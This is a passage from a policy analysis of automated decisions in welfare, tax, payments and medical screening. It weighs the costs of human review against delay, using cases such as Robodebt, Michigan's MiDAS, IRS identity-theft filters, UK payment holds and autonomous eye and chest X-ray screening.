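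Demand for assistance was also changing. Slides by Schlyter (2018), a manager at the municipality, show that the number of people leaving assistance for work or study rose from 369 in 2016 to 450 in 2017, while the amount paid out fell by 11%. Fewer claims would shorten the queue on their own. Applicants also had to agree to a plan for finding work, which some resented. If the plan put off people who were entitled to help, part of the fall would reflect lost access, which the one-day figure doesn't measure. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen didn't interview any applicants.

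The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) examined automated decisions on parental benefit, personal income tax and learner's permits. It found that automation had made the agencies more efficient, but that they did too little to control and follow up the decisions.

For years, the US Social Security Administration let examiners in about twenty states decide many disability claims without a doctor's signature. In the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015, Congress required a medical or psychological consultant to take part in every initial decision, and the agency phased out examiner-only decisions by the end of 2018. The consultants reviewed human decisions, not automated ones, but each file still had to wait for a scarce specialist.

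National waiting times can't show how much delay the doctor's signature added. The average wait for an initial decision rose from about 120 days in 2019 to about 218 in 2023, but the signature was required throughout that period, so something else must explain the increase. The pandemic disrupted medical examinations, and state offices lost many experienced examiners. A fairer test would compare the states that lost the exception between 2016 and 2018 with states that had always needed the signature, and would also check whether the doctors changed any decisions.

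American law also reserves some decisions for public employees. In the federal food assistance programme, for example, staff hired under a state's merit system must certify that a household is eligible. The rule mainly limits the use of contractors, but it also stops a state from leaving the whole decision to a vendor's software. Its effect on waiting times is hard to isolate because it applies in every state, and offices differ in staffing, caseload and computer systems.

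Indiana's experience suggests that requiring an official to make the final decision offers limited protection. From 2007, IBM and its partners ran call centres and handled documents for the state's benefit programmes, while state employees kept the final decision. Many people lost benefits after their paperwork went missing, because their files then made it look as if they had failed to cooperate. A state employee who sees only that a document is missing has little reason to question the refusal. Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009.

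### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to recover suspected welfare overpayments. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide payslips or other evidence, it spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

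Averaging income over a year fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. The worker's average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore counts A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits, and produces a debt the worker doesn't owe.

The Federal Court found in June 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had already agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. The court-approved settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. There is no simple error rate because some of these people may have been overpaid. But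 averaging could not prove an overpayment, so debts based on averaging alone had no lawful basis.

Whether per-case review would have stopped this depends on what the reviewer had to check. Before Robodebt, officials looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. An official who requested payslips for the worker above would have seen that the wages stopped when the benefits began. But an official who only checked the software's arithmetic would have found no mistake and approved the debt, because the error was in using averaged income at all.

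Proper review would also have limited the number of people harmed. At its height the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as officials had previously handled in a year. At the old pace, officials would have needed more than 21 years to review 433,000 people. Unlike most backlogs, this one would have protected the people in it, because they were waiting for a false demand. Real overpayments would have gone uncollected for longer, which would have cost taxpayers money but done much less harm than the scheme did.

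The government could also have stopped the scheme without reviewing individual cases. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way was inconsistent with social security law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, set aside several debts because averaging did not prove what people had earned in a given fortnight. The government neither appealed nor changed the method, so these human reviews helped only the people whose debts were set aside. In its 2023 report, the royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "crude and cruel" and directed much of its criticism at ministers and senior officials who had ignored or avoided such warnings.

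### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan allows a rare comparison between decisions made with and without human involvement. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread wages evenly over several weeks, which caused the same kind of error as in Australia. When it found a difference, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using after they found work. If the claimant did not reply, the system could record a finding of fraud, and the claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

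The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were wrong. The agency had refunded about $21 million by August 2017, and the state agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. Neither sum could fully make up for the harm, since the state had taken wages and tax refunds from people who had done nothing wrong, and some of them went bankrupt.

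Human involvement seems to have helped, but not nearly enough. If the agency's staff had had the same 44% error rate on the cases that software decided alone, they would still have wrongly accused about 17,700 people. The number could have been higher, because the agency didn't assign cases at random and staff may have handled ones in which fraud was easier to judge.

Staff couldn't establish fraud by reading more closely, because fraud requires intent and an unanswered questionnaire is almost no evidence of intent. An official who accepted silence as proof would have reached the same wrong result as the software. To avoid this, the official would have had to reach the claimant or refuse to find fraud without other evidence.

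The state could have afforded that kind of review. Spending an hour on each of the 62,784 cases would have taken about 39 staff-years, or 21 officials working full time over those 22 months. Even at $100,000 per staff-year, that would have cost about $4 million, a fraction of what the state later paid back. The wait would also have done innocent claimants little harm if the agency had kept paying them and collected nothing until an official had decided.

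## Refunds and payments held on suspicion of fraud

Michigan could have kept paying claimants while an official investigated each suspected fraud. A tax agency or bank that suspects theft usually holds the money before investigating, because it rarely recovers money that has reached a thief. Software makes this decision almost at once, and the person owed the money then has to get the hold lifted.

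Here the software holds the payment before anyone reviews it, whereas in the housing office nothing happened until an official approved the claim. If a person had to approve every hold before it began, the agency would have to pay the thief or make everyone wait. If a person had to approve every release, honest people flagged by mistake would wait longer. These mistakes, called false positives, are often more common in fraud control than confirmed frauds.

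### From flag to refund

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, screens tax returns for identity theft, in which someone files in another person's name to collect a refund. According to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS had 76 filters for the 2025 filing season that looked for features of known or suspected thefts. When a filter flags a return, the IRS generally holds the refund and keeps the return off the taxpayer's account.

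The IRS then compares the return with other data and, if they confirm that it is genuine, releases it without contacting the taxpayer. Each week it also drops some flagged returns that it judges unlikely to be thefts after further analysis, without establishing who filed them. For the rest, it sends a letter asking the taxpayer to prove their identity and confirm what is on the return.

Taxpayers can do this online, by telephone, by post or at a local office, and IRS managers told TIGTA that most do it online. The IRS then posts the return and pays the refund, unless another check finds a problem. If the taxpayer says that someone else filed the return, the IRS stops processing it and marks the account. The IRS can therefore hold a refund for weeks without any of the delay coming from a wait for an official's review.

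### What the filters catch

The filters selected about 7.5 million returns from 2024 to November 2025. The IRS confirmed 329,000 of them as identity theft and counted $7.0 billion in refunds as protected. It resolved 955,000 selections without writing to the taxpayer. Of the returns selected in processing year 2024, 52% were legitimate, down from 55% the year before.

Only 4.4% of the selected returns were confirmed thefts. If about half were legitimate, more than 40% fit neither group. Some of those were probably unconfirmed thefts, and others came from honest taxpayers who never answered the letter, so the IRS has probably undercounted both the thefts it caught and its false positives.

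The *Fiscal Year 2027 Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation within the IRS, gives figures from near the end of the last two filing seasons. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Returns selected for identity checks | By mid-April 2025 | By mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All selections | 2.3 million | 2.6 million |
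| Released after the taxpayer verified them | 737,000 | 887,000 |
| Released from IRS records alone | 24,000 | 269,000 |
| Confirmed as identity theft | 68,000 | 59,000 |
| Not yet resolved | about 1.5 million | about 1.4 million |

The most encouraging change, shown in the third row, is that the IRS released eleven times as many returns from its own records, without sending those taxpayers the letter or adding to the calls its staff had to answer. It could probably release more if it had the records sooner. In the 2024 season it lacked the matching forms for 15 million of the 20 million returns that reported pension and retirement income, because payers have until 31 March to send them. TIGTA recommended asking for legislation to make that deadline earlier, and the IRS agreed.

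Most taxpayers are unaffected. The filters stopped 2.4 million legitimate returns in 2024, or 1.4% of all returns filed. Bramwell (2026), in *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*, reported that just over a million refunds missed the normal processing time in the 2026 season, with an average wait of about five and a half weeks. That count includes returns suspended for any reason, including simple errors.

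### Waiting for the taxpayer

The letter asks for a reply within 30 days. In the 2023 season, taxpayers took 52 days on average to authenticate, and some took more than six months, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Study Why Taxpayers Often Take a Long Time to Authenticate Their Identity*. The IRS then posted their returns within 13 days on average in 2023 and 2024. The total is about 65 days, four-fifths of it before the taxpayer authenticates.

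Taxpayers don't cause all of the delay in those 52 days, because some need a member of staff to finish the process. The most common letter offers a website and a telephone number, but another version offers only the telephone, and a rarely used one requires a visit. In the 2026 season the authentication line received 2.4 million calls, and staff answered 19% of them after an average of 20 minutes on hold. People who can't get through often call again, so the share of taxpayers who eventually reached someone must be higher. Visits were difficult too, because only 42 of the 353 local offices were fully staffed.

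More telephone staff would help these callers but not the people who never saw the letter. The IRS went from sending two letters to one in late 2020. If nobody replies, it presumes that a thief filed the return, keeps the refund and eventually archives the return.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024) tested that presumption by looking for people whose 2020 refund was still frozen, but who had filed for 2021 without any sign of identity theft and whose wages and withheld tax were consistent with the IRS's records. It found more than 88,000. Half had reported incomes below $7,500, and the median refund was about $1,800.

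In December 2023 the researchers wrote to nearly 4,000 of these people, offering help with authentication, and wrote again a month later. Just over 7% then proved their identity, compared with 3.1% of those who got no letter. The offer of help may have mattered as well as the reminder. More people might have responded if the helpline had worked properly, since callers heard a recording that a reply could take four weeks.

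If the same letters had gone to all 88,000, about 3,500 more people would have authenticated and, at $1,800 each, recovered about $6 million, far more than the postage would have cost. But more than nine in ten people still did not authenticate, so reminders would solve only part of the problem. The IRS says its online refund tracker now tells people about the letter. The Taxpayer Advocate Service replied that its research showed a follow-up letter significantly increases responses.

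Another 49,510 taxpayers proved that their 2020 returns were genuine after the IRS had archived them. They took 18 months on average. Nobody knows how many others have given up. Their loss resembles an access cost, although lost letters may have contributed to it as much as staff shortages.

### When the filters miss a thief

People wait much longer if a thief has successfully filed a return in their name. The IRS rejects the real taxpayer's electronic return because it already has one in that name. The taxpayer must then send a paper return with an affidavit, and gets no refund until an employee resolves the case. More than 500,000 of these cases were pending in April 2026, and the average case took about 20 months.

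In IRS identity theft cases, most of the wait comes before anyone opens the file. *IRS mired in backlog of identity theft cases, report finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a second audit by the inspector general, which examined 114 cases that the IRS closed in fiscal year 2023. The cases took 655 days on average, and only four met the 120-day target. Yet once staff received the cases that taxpayers had reported themselves, they resolved 54% of them within 30 days, and a few on the same day.

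The IRS also paid about $124 million in interest on these late refunds over three fiscal years. At $100,000 per staff-year, this would have paid for about 400 more employees throughout the period, in a unit that had 1,321 in February 2026. Interest partly compensates victims who can afford to wait, but many cannot. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* reported that 69% of the victims whose cases the IRS had resolved had incomes at or below 250% of the poverty line.

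It is unclear whether the backlog is shrinking. The inspector general reported that it fell from 473,608 cases to 315,740 during fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. The Taxpayer Advocate counted more than 500,000 seven months later, but that was in the middle of the busiest season, and the count may include cases that the inspector general left out. The average time per case has fallen slowly, from 676 days in fiscal 2024 to 600 in the first part of fiscal 2026.

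The same employees also answer telephones during the filing season. In June the Taxpayer Advocate Service put this at 15% of their hours, but in August its *Reduce Average Time to Resolve Identity Theft Victim Assistance Cases* put the share at about 82%, with 16% spent on cases. If the August figure is right, the unit could do several times as much casework during the season without hiring anyone, provided someone else took the calls.

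The inspector general recommended sorting cases by complexity and assigning them faster. The IRS agreed, but said it would explore using AI for this instead of taking trained staff off casework. By August it had begun screening for cases it could close automatically or quickly. The Taxpayer Advocate found no sign that the victims most in need were being moved to the front of the queue.

The IRS could also prevent some of these cases by flagging more returns, but it would then hold more legitimate refunds. TIGTA reports that fraud was rising among returns with a certain feature, redacted in the published audit, and that some filters had excluded these returns. In 2024 the IRS stopped excluding them. Selections rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share of selected returns that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%.

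The extra selections included about 114,000 legitimate returns and 71,000 others, so 62% of the additional holds affected honest taxpayers, or about 1.6 legitimate returns for each suspect one. At 65 days each, those 1.6 holds add up to 104 days of waiting, while one victim of a theft that gets through waits about 600 days. On waiting time alone, the change was worthwhile if at least one in six of the extra suspect returns would otherwise have produced a victim's case. It probably looks better once the stolen refunds are counted, but worse for the honest taxpayers who never answer the letter and lose their whole refund.

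### Payments that leave no time for a person

A tax refund is still useful if it arrives a few weeks late, but a shopper at a till needs an answer within seconds. Visa's network alone processed about 234 billion transactions in the year to September 2024, or more than 7,000 a second. Having a person review each one for 30 seconds would require about 1.2 million full-time workers.

The card issuer's software therefore approves or declines the payment on its own. In uncertain cases, it may ask the cardholder to enter a code or approve the purchase in an app, or it may decline the payment and send a text asking whether the purchase was genuine. A customer who answers yes can usually try again. Fraud staff see only a small share of these cases, often after a customer rings to complain. Customers usually clear the hold themselves, as do most taxpayers whose refunds are flagged. The hold may only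 briefly embarrass a customer who has a second card, but a customer without one could be left with nowhere to stay that night.

Bank transfers are harder to reverse than card payments, and instant transfers leave even less time for review. Under EU rules, an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour. Britain's Faster Payments system, which usually delivers money within seconds, carried about 5 billion payments in 2024. Reviewing each one for a minute would take around 52,000 full-time staff.

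The EU has already removed one check because people could not do it in time. Banks used to compare the names on each transfer with sanctions lists, and most of the matches were innocent people with similar names. Staff couldn't clear a match within the ten seconds allowed for an instant payment, so banks rejected legitimate payments. The sanctions still apply, but under the Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, banks must check their own customers against the EU's lists at least once a day and may not repeat that check for each instant transfer.

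Fraud depends more on the particular payment, so a daily check of customers can't replace every hold. In a common type of scam, a criminal posing as a bank, builder or romantic partner persuades the victim to send money. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted about 186,000 such cases in Britain in 2024, with losses of £451 million. A text asking whether the customer made the payment is little use, because the victim made it and will say so. An employee has a better chance of exposing the scam by asking what the payment is for and who suggested it.

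Because scams are rare, even accurate software holds mostly legitimate payments. Suppose it flags 80% of scams and one in a thousand legitimate payments, and each scam is a single payment. Out of 5 billion payments, it would hold about 149,000 scams and 5 million legitimate payments, or about 34 legitimate payments for every scam. At 15 minutes per held payment, the banking industry would need about 800 full-time staff to review them, which is feasible.

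If those conversations stopped half of the flagged scams, they would save about £180 million, or £35 for each payment held. Each call would take £5 of staff time, so the holds would be worthwhile if the delay cost the average customer less than about £30. But if the software were slightly less accurate and flagged five legitimate payments in a thousand, the saving would drop to about £7 per hold, and the holds would be worthwhile only if the delay cost the average customer less than about £2.

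### Britain's extra 72 hours

Until 30 October 2024, a British bank generally had to complete or refuse a transfer by the end of the business day after it received the order. This gave staff little time to reach a customer who wasn't answering the phone or had been coached by a scammer to insist that nothing was wrong. Since then, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations have let banks delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 more hours.

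To delay a payment, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. It must also need the extra time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. By the same deadline, it normally has to tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what they need to do. The bank is liable for any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay.

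The 72 hours are three business days, so the hold can last more than three calendar days. A bank that receives an order on a Thursday may be able to hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday. A tenant who needs to pay a deposit on Friday could lose the flat, and a refund of interest and charges wouldn't make up for that.

The rule permits a delay but doesn't require a person to review the payment. A bank could use the time to send automated messages, although these would probably work less well against a scam in which the victim trusts the criminal. The bank also needs grounds for suspecting the particular payment, so it can't hold every large transfer as a precaution.

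Banks have a strong incentive to use their power to hold payments. Since 7 October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. A bank therefore bears much of the loss when it lets a scam through, but most of the harm from an unnecessary hold falls on an honest customer. This could lead banks to hold too many payments, even if every employee follows the rule in good faith.

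No public evaluation appears to show how many payments banks have delayed under the rule, how much fraud the delays prevented or how many of the delayed payments were legitimate. National fraud totals can't isolate the rule's effect. Reimbursement began only three weeks before the rule took effect, so a later fall in losses could be due to either one, or to changes in what criminals do.

Banks could resolve much of this uncertainty by recording what happened to each held payment. Some customers cancel after a conversation, others confirm and the payment goes ahead, and a few of those later report a scam. Customers may also cancel legitimate payments because they missed the deadline for paying. Banks would therefore need to ask a sample of customers why they cancelled before counting cancellations as prevented fraud.

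### Before a hold becomes a freeze

The argument for a human check gets stronger as a hold goes on. A delay of an hour rarely matters, but an account frozen for a month can leave someone unable to pay rent or an employer unable to pay wages. The number of cases also falls as customers respond. If the first contact settled 99% of the 5.15 million holds in the example above, about 51,500 would remain. Spending an hour on each would take about 32 staff-years.

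Bank of America's handling of unemployment benefits shows what can happen without human review. The bank paid benefits onto prepaid cards for California and other states, and fraud rose sharply during the pandemic. In 2020 it began using an automated filter in place of proper investigations when cardholders reported unauthorised transactions. The filter froze the accounts of many people who had done nothing wrong, and some went without their benefits for weeks or months. In 2022 two federal regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million and ordered it to compensate customers.

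The filter did not look at the disputed transactions or speak to the cardholder, as an investigator could have. The freeze also cut people off from money they needed while they tried to prove their innocence. But requiring a person to approve each release would have helped them little if the bank had too few investigators. The American identity-theft victims wait 20 months under what is in practice the same requirement.

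A better rule would end the hold after a fixed time unless a person reviews the case and extends it. British money-laundering law comes close to this. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may assume it has consent. A refusal stops the payment for another 31 days, and a longer freeze needs a court's approval. When the agency is short of staff, payments therefore tend to be released rather than held. Customers may still find it hard to object during the hold, because the bank can commit an offence by revealing that it has made a report.

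The weakness of automatic release is that a criminal may only have to wait. This matters less when the bank has already identified the owner of the account holding the money, since investigators can often still trace it. It matters much more for a tax refund that a stranger may have claimed, and the IRS would be foolish to pay every refund whose claimant had ignored its letter for two months.

For those refunds, an employee could judge whether the taxpayer's silence is really a sign of theft before the IRS archives the return. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 88,000 returns that the Taxpayer Advocate found were likely legitimate would take about 14 staff-years. The employee couldn't confirm the taxpayer's identity from the file, but could look for a newer address and try to contact them again.

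## Screening tests read without a clinician

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, usually without early symptoms, and timely treatment can often prevent blindness. Patients who are never screened may lose their sight without ever appearing on a waiting list. By one national measure, only 15.3% of American adults with diabetes had the recommended eye exam in 2018, partly because the exam usually means a second appointment with a specialist somewhere else. A nurse with a camera can work wherever the patient already goes.

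### From photograph to referral

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system allowed to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a clinician. A trained assistant photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic nerve and once on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. Software checks each photograph's quality and prompts the assistant to retake poor ones. This takes five to ten minutes, and the result follows within 60 seconds. If it shows disease, the patient should see a specialist. Otherwise, the patient should come back in 12 months. If three attempts produce no usable photograph, the patient gets a referral instead of a result.

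Software that advises a reader may use much the same algorithm. In an emergency department, for example, it might outline a possible fracture on an X-ray, but a doctor or nurse still looks at the whole image and decides. With IDx-DR, no clinician needs to look at the photographs before the patient gets the result.

A specialist examines the patients whom IDx-DR refers, if they attend the appointment. Only an all-clear is final without human review, and a wrong all-clear does the most harm. Unlike a tenant who is wrongly refused an allowance, a patient who is wrongly told that their eyes are healthy does not know to complain, so a right to human review on request offers almost no protection here.

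The quality check can also bring back the access problem. When Google tried its eye-screening software in Thai clinics, the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images, often because nurses had taken them in poorly lit rooms. Some patients whose images were rejected had to travel to a specialist on another day, although nothing suggested they were ill.

### An exam during the diabetes appointment

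The 2024 ACCESS trial tested whether an autonomous eye exam gets more young people screened. Researchers at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore recruited 164 patients aged 8 to 21 who had not had an eye exam in the previous six months. They randomly assigned 81 to an IDx-DR exam on the spot. The other 83 got a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered and how to arrange it.

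All 81 patients in the first group completed the exam, compared with 22% of the referred group within six months. IDx-DR reported disease in 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) then saw a specialist.

The 100% figure is less surprising because these patients were already in the clinic and had agreed to take part, and some knew the system from an earlier study. More importantly, the trial both moved the camera into the clinic and removed the human reader, so it can't show how much of the gain came from automation. A clinic that took the same photographs and sent them to a human grader would probably also have examined nearly everyone.

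The follow-up figures also need care. The 64% rate is for patients who had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the 22% rate is for patients who had heard only that they were due for a routine check. The first group would probably be keener to attend.

A retina specialist later read all the photographs as a precaution, because the FDA had authorised IDx-DR only for adults. The specialist found no missed disease but judged 15 of the 25 positive results to be false, which meant the system had wrongly flagged 21.1% of the healthy patients. Most of the referrals were therefore false positives, but the system still spared 56 patients a specialist visit. The trial did not follow patients long enough to measure whether the system saved their sight.

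### Faster results and busier clinics

A trial in Rwanda comes closer to isolating the effect of waiting for a human grader. It enrolled 275 patients with diabetes. Half received an immediate result from screening software, and the others waited three to five days for human graders. Of those with an immediate result, 51.5% followed through on a referral, compared with 39.6% of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that even a few days' wait can reduce the number of patients who follow through by almost a quarter.

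A human grader could also give an immediate result if one were free whenever a patient sat down at the camera. That would mean paying graders to be idle for much of the day, for the reasons given in the discussion of queues.

England's eye-screening programme sends photographs to trained graders, who read them remotely. A study published in 2025 tested whether software could read them as well, running eight commercial systems on about 203,000 past screening visits in north-east London. Their sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, ranged from 96.7% to 99.8% for moderate to severe disease, but was as low as 83.7% for milder disease that still warranted referral. The systems also differed widely in how many healthy patients they flagged, so a good result for one is weak evidence that another will perform well. Because the researchers treated the human graders' final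 verdict as correct, a system could not score better than the graders, even where it was right and they were wrong.

A trial at a Bangladeshi eye hospital randomly assigned 105 clinic days to two groups. On 51 days, patients with diabetes whom IDx-DR cleared could leave without seeing the specialist, and on the other 54 everyone saw the specialist. Clinics completed 1.59 patient visits per specialist hour on the automated days and 1.14 on the others, an increase of about 40%. This counts visits that the software completed alone, so the specialists did not work faster. The gain is useful only if other patients are waiting to fill the freed time, as they usually are where eye doctors are scarce. The founder of the company behind IDx-DR took part in both this trial and the Baltimore trial, so the results should be replicated independently.

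### Missed by the machine or never examined

Suppose a region has 10,000 people with diabetes, of whom 1,000 have eye disease that needs a specialist. It can refer everyone to a specialist, take photographs at diabetes clinics for people to grade a few days later, or use an autonomous system at the same clinics.

IDx-DR detected 87% of disease in the adult trial that supported its authorisation. The assumptions here are that human readers detect 95%, that 40% of people attend a specialist when referred for a routine exam, and that clinics photograph 90% of their patients. A further assumption is that 64% of patients see a specialist after an immediate positive result, as in Baltimore, and 49% after a delayed one. The 49% is the Baltimore figure reduced by the proportion found in Rwanda.

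| Of 1,000 people with eye disease | Refer everyone | Clinic photographs, human graders | Clinic photographs, autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never examined | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the reader | 20 | 45 | 117 |
| Detected, but never see a specialist | 0 | 436 | 282 |
| Detected and seen by a specialist | 380 | 419 | 501 |

The autonomous system gets the most people to a specialist, even though it makes by far the most reading errors. It misses 97 more people than the specialists do, but 500 more people go unexamined under referral. Compared with human graders, it misses 72 more people, while 154 fewer drop out between the result and the appointment.

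These conclusions depend on local attendance. Referring everyone would be the best of the three options if more than 53% of people attended when referred. American estimates for young people with diabetes range from 35% to 72%, so attendance could realistically be above or below that threshold. Human graders would do better if more than 59% of the patients they flagged saw a specialist. A region might reach that rate by telephoning people with positive results, and could then keep the human reader and avoid most of the harm from waiting.

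The autonomous system takes up less specialist time than referring everyone, which produces 4,000 specialist visits. At the 9% false-positive rate from the adult trial, the system flags 729 healthy people, and if 64% of all the people it flags attend, it produces about 970 visits. The people it misses are also tested again a year later, when their disease may be easier to detect, whereas people who ignore one referral will often ignore the next.

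### Why a British X-ray needs a person

Scotland's national screening programme has let software filter out healthy retinal photographs for more than a decade. It has been free to do so because retinal cameras use ordinary light. X-rays expose patients to radiation, so a hospital that takes a chest X-ray or a mammogram must follow another law.

The *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* require the employer, usually an NHS trust, to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure. The *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* define clinical evaluation as interpreting the information from the exposure, "including the outcome and implications". An "operator", meaning someone the employer has authorised, carries out the evaluation and must be adequately trained.

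The explicit bar on autonomous software is in the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, which allows software to support an evaluation but says it "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance isn't binding, and only a court could settle what the regulations mean. However, the NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* tells developers that AI cannot legally replace human decisions on these images, and a hospital would be unwise to act on a different reading.

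The operator need not be a radiologist. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026) gives examples including an intensive-care doctor who checks a tube's position on a chest X-ray, and nurse practitioners who look for fractures with the help of AI. The employer has to train them and confirm that they are competent. AI may also sort the films by urgency.

The rule exists because radiation carries a small risk, which only a useful result can justify. An X-ray that nobody evaluates exposes the patient to that risk without any benefit. This is a good reason to require that every X-ray be evaluated, but a weaker reason to require that a person do it. The rule also doesn't depend on how hard the image is to read. It covers an X-ray of a wrist but not an MRI scan of the brain, because MRI uses no ionising radiation.

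Some companies have obtained certification elsewhere in Europe for software that reports normal scans without a clinician. Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, described it in *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) as the only system with European certification to report normal chest X-rays by itself. According to Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026), the German company Vara obtained certification in September 2026 to report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist. Certification allows a company to sell the product for that purpose, but a country's own rules may still require a doctor to read the image.

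### Scans that wait a month

NHS England's target, as quoted by the Royal College of Radiologists, is that no scan report should take longer than four weeks "under any circumstance". In 2024, 976,000 reports in England took more than a month, 28% more than the year before, according to the College's *Radiology delays worst on record despite spend on private providers soaring* (2025). The figure was again close to a million in 2025. That is about one in fifty of the more than 45 million imaging tests England carries out each year, but some of the patients who waited will have had cancer.

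AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reports a 4.7% increase in the radiology workforce in 2024, well short of the 8% rise in demand for CT and MRI scans. The UK is short of almost 2,000 radiologists, or 29% of the number it needs. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) describes a US study of 2.9 million outpatient scans under Medicare, in which the time from scan to interpretation rose by 27% between 2023 and 2024.

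British hospitals spent £362 million on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff in 2025 to cover a shortage of radiologists, more than it would have cost to employ enough consultants to close the gap, according to *UK Radiology Workforce Gap Widens*. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 90% of radiology leaders worried that outsourced reports need double-checking, which takes up the time of the staff outsourcing was meant to relieve.

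AI has so far done little to reduce radiology workloads. In the College's 2024 census, 56% of radiology departments that used AI reported no effect on workload and 37% reported more work, which leaves at most 7% with less. The review rule probably explains part of this. If a person must read every film, software can save time only by speeding up that reading, and each false alarm slows it down. Radiologists will still read the films under a £20 million plan to bring chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029, with the software as a second check, according to Good News For The UK's *Government invests £20m to roll out AI for NHS chest X-ray analysis* (2026).

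### Chest X-rays that software calls normal

Autonomous chest X-ray software scores each film by how abnormal it looks and issues a normal report only for those with the lowest scores. A person reads all the others. The developer can make the cut-off stricter, which clears fewer abnormal films but also saves less work.

Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) studied how two NHS trusts used software of this kind, made by Behold.ai, on X-rays requested by GPs. The trusts used it as decision support, so people remained responsible for the reports. Over six weeks the software processed 4,654 X-rays, taking about seven seconds each, and marked 930 as normal with high confidence. Radiologists who audited the results found abnormalities on 36 of the 930 and considered none of them clinically significant. Behold.ai staff took part in the study.

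Danish researchers tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients and judged its readings against those of a panel of chest radiologists. They also ran another company's software on X-rays from 1,961 patients and compared several cut-offs.

| Test | Films cleared without a reader | Abnormal films among them |
|---|---|---|
| Behold.ai software, two NHS trusts | 20% | 36 of 930 |
| ChestLink, Danish hospitals | 8.5% | 10 of 130 |
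| Other software, Danish hospitals, strict cut-off | about 9% | about 1 of 180 |
| Other software, Danish hospitals, looser cut-off | about 21% | about 25 of 410 |

The savings are well below what the marketing suggests. Oxipit's *UKIO 2024 highlights* said that ChestLink could clear up to 40% of normal films, and that up to 80% of films in primary care may be normal. At those rates, it would remove almost a third of the work there. In the Danish test, ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal films, and most hospital patients' films weren't normal. A GP's patients are healthier, so ChestLink should clear a larger share of their films.

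ChestLink missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal films, and one of the 617 that the panel called critical. In their original reports, radiologists had identified only 72% of the abnormal films and about 94% of the critical ones. The 72% figure probably understates their accuracy, because a radiologist may leave out a finding that is trivial or that the patient's doctor already knows about. The critical films are a fairer comparison, and the software did better on those too.

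In the other Danish study, researchers set the software to catch the same share of abnormal films as the radiologists' reports. At that setting, it made about twice as many critical misses as the reports did, and its mistakes were more serious on average. An autonomous system therefore needs a much stricter cut-off than one that only matches radiologists' detection rate.

Even successful software of this kind would do little to relieve the shortage of readers. England takes about 7.2 million chest X-rays a year. If software cleared 20% of them, and a person would have spent two minutes reading each one, it would save 48,000 hours, or about 30 staff-years. Britain is short of almost 2,000 radiologists. The saving is small because chest X-rays are quick to read. Much of radiologists' workload is CT and MRI scans, which take far longer.

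Patients whose films the software clears would gain the most speed, since they would get their results within minutes, but they also have the least to lose by waiting. A patient with a tumour benefits mainly from reaching a reader sooner, and hospitals can already arrange that under the present rule by using software to move suspicious films to the front of the queue. In a department with a month-long backlog, this could save the patient weeks.

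### Fewer readings of each mammogram

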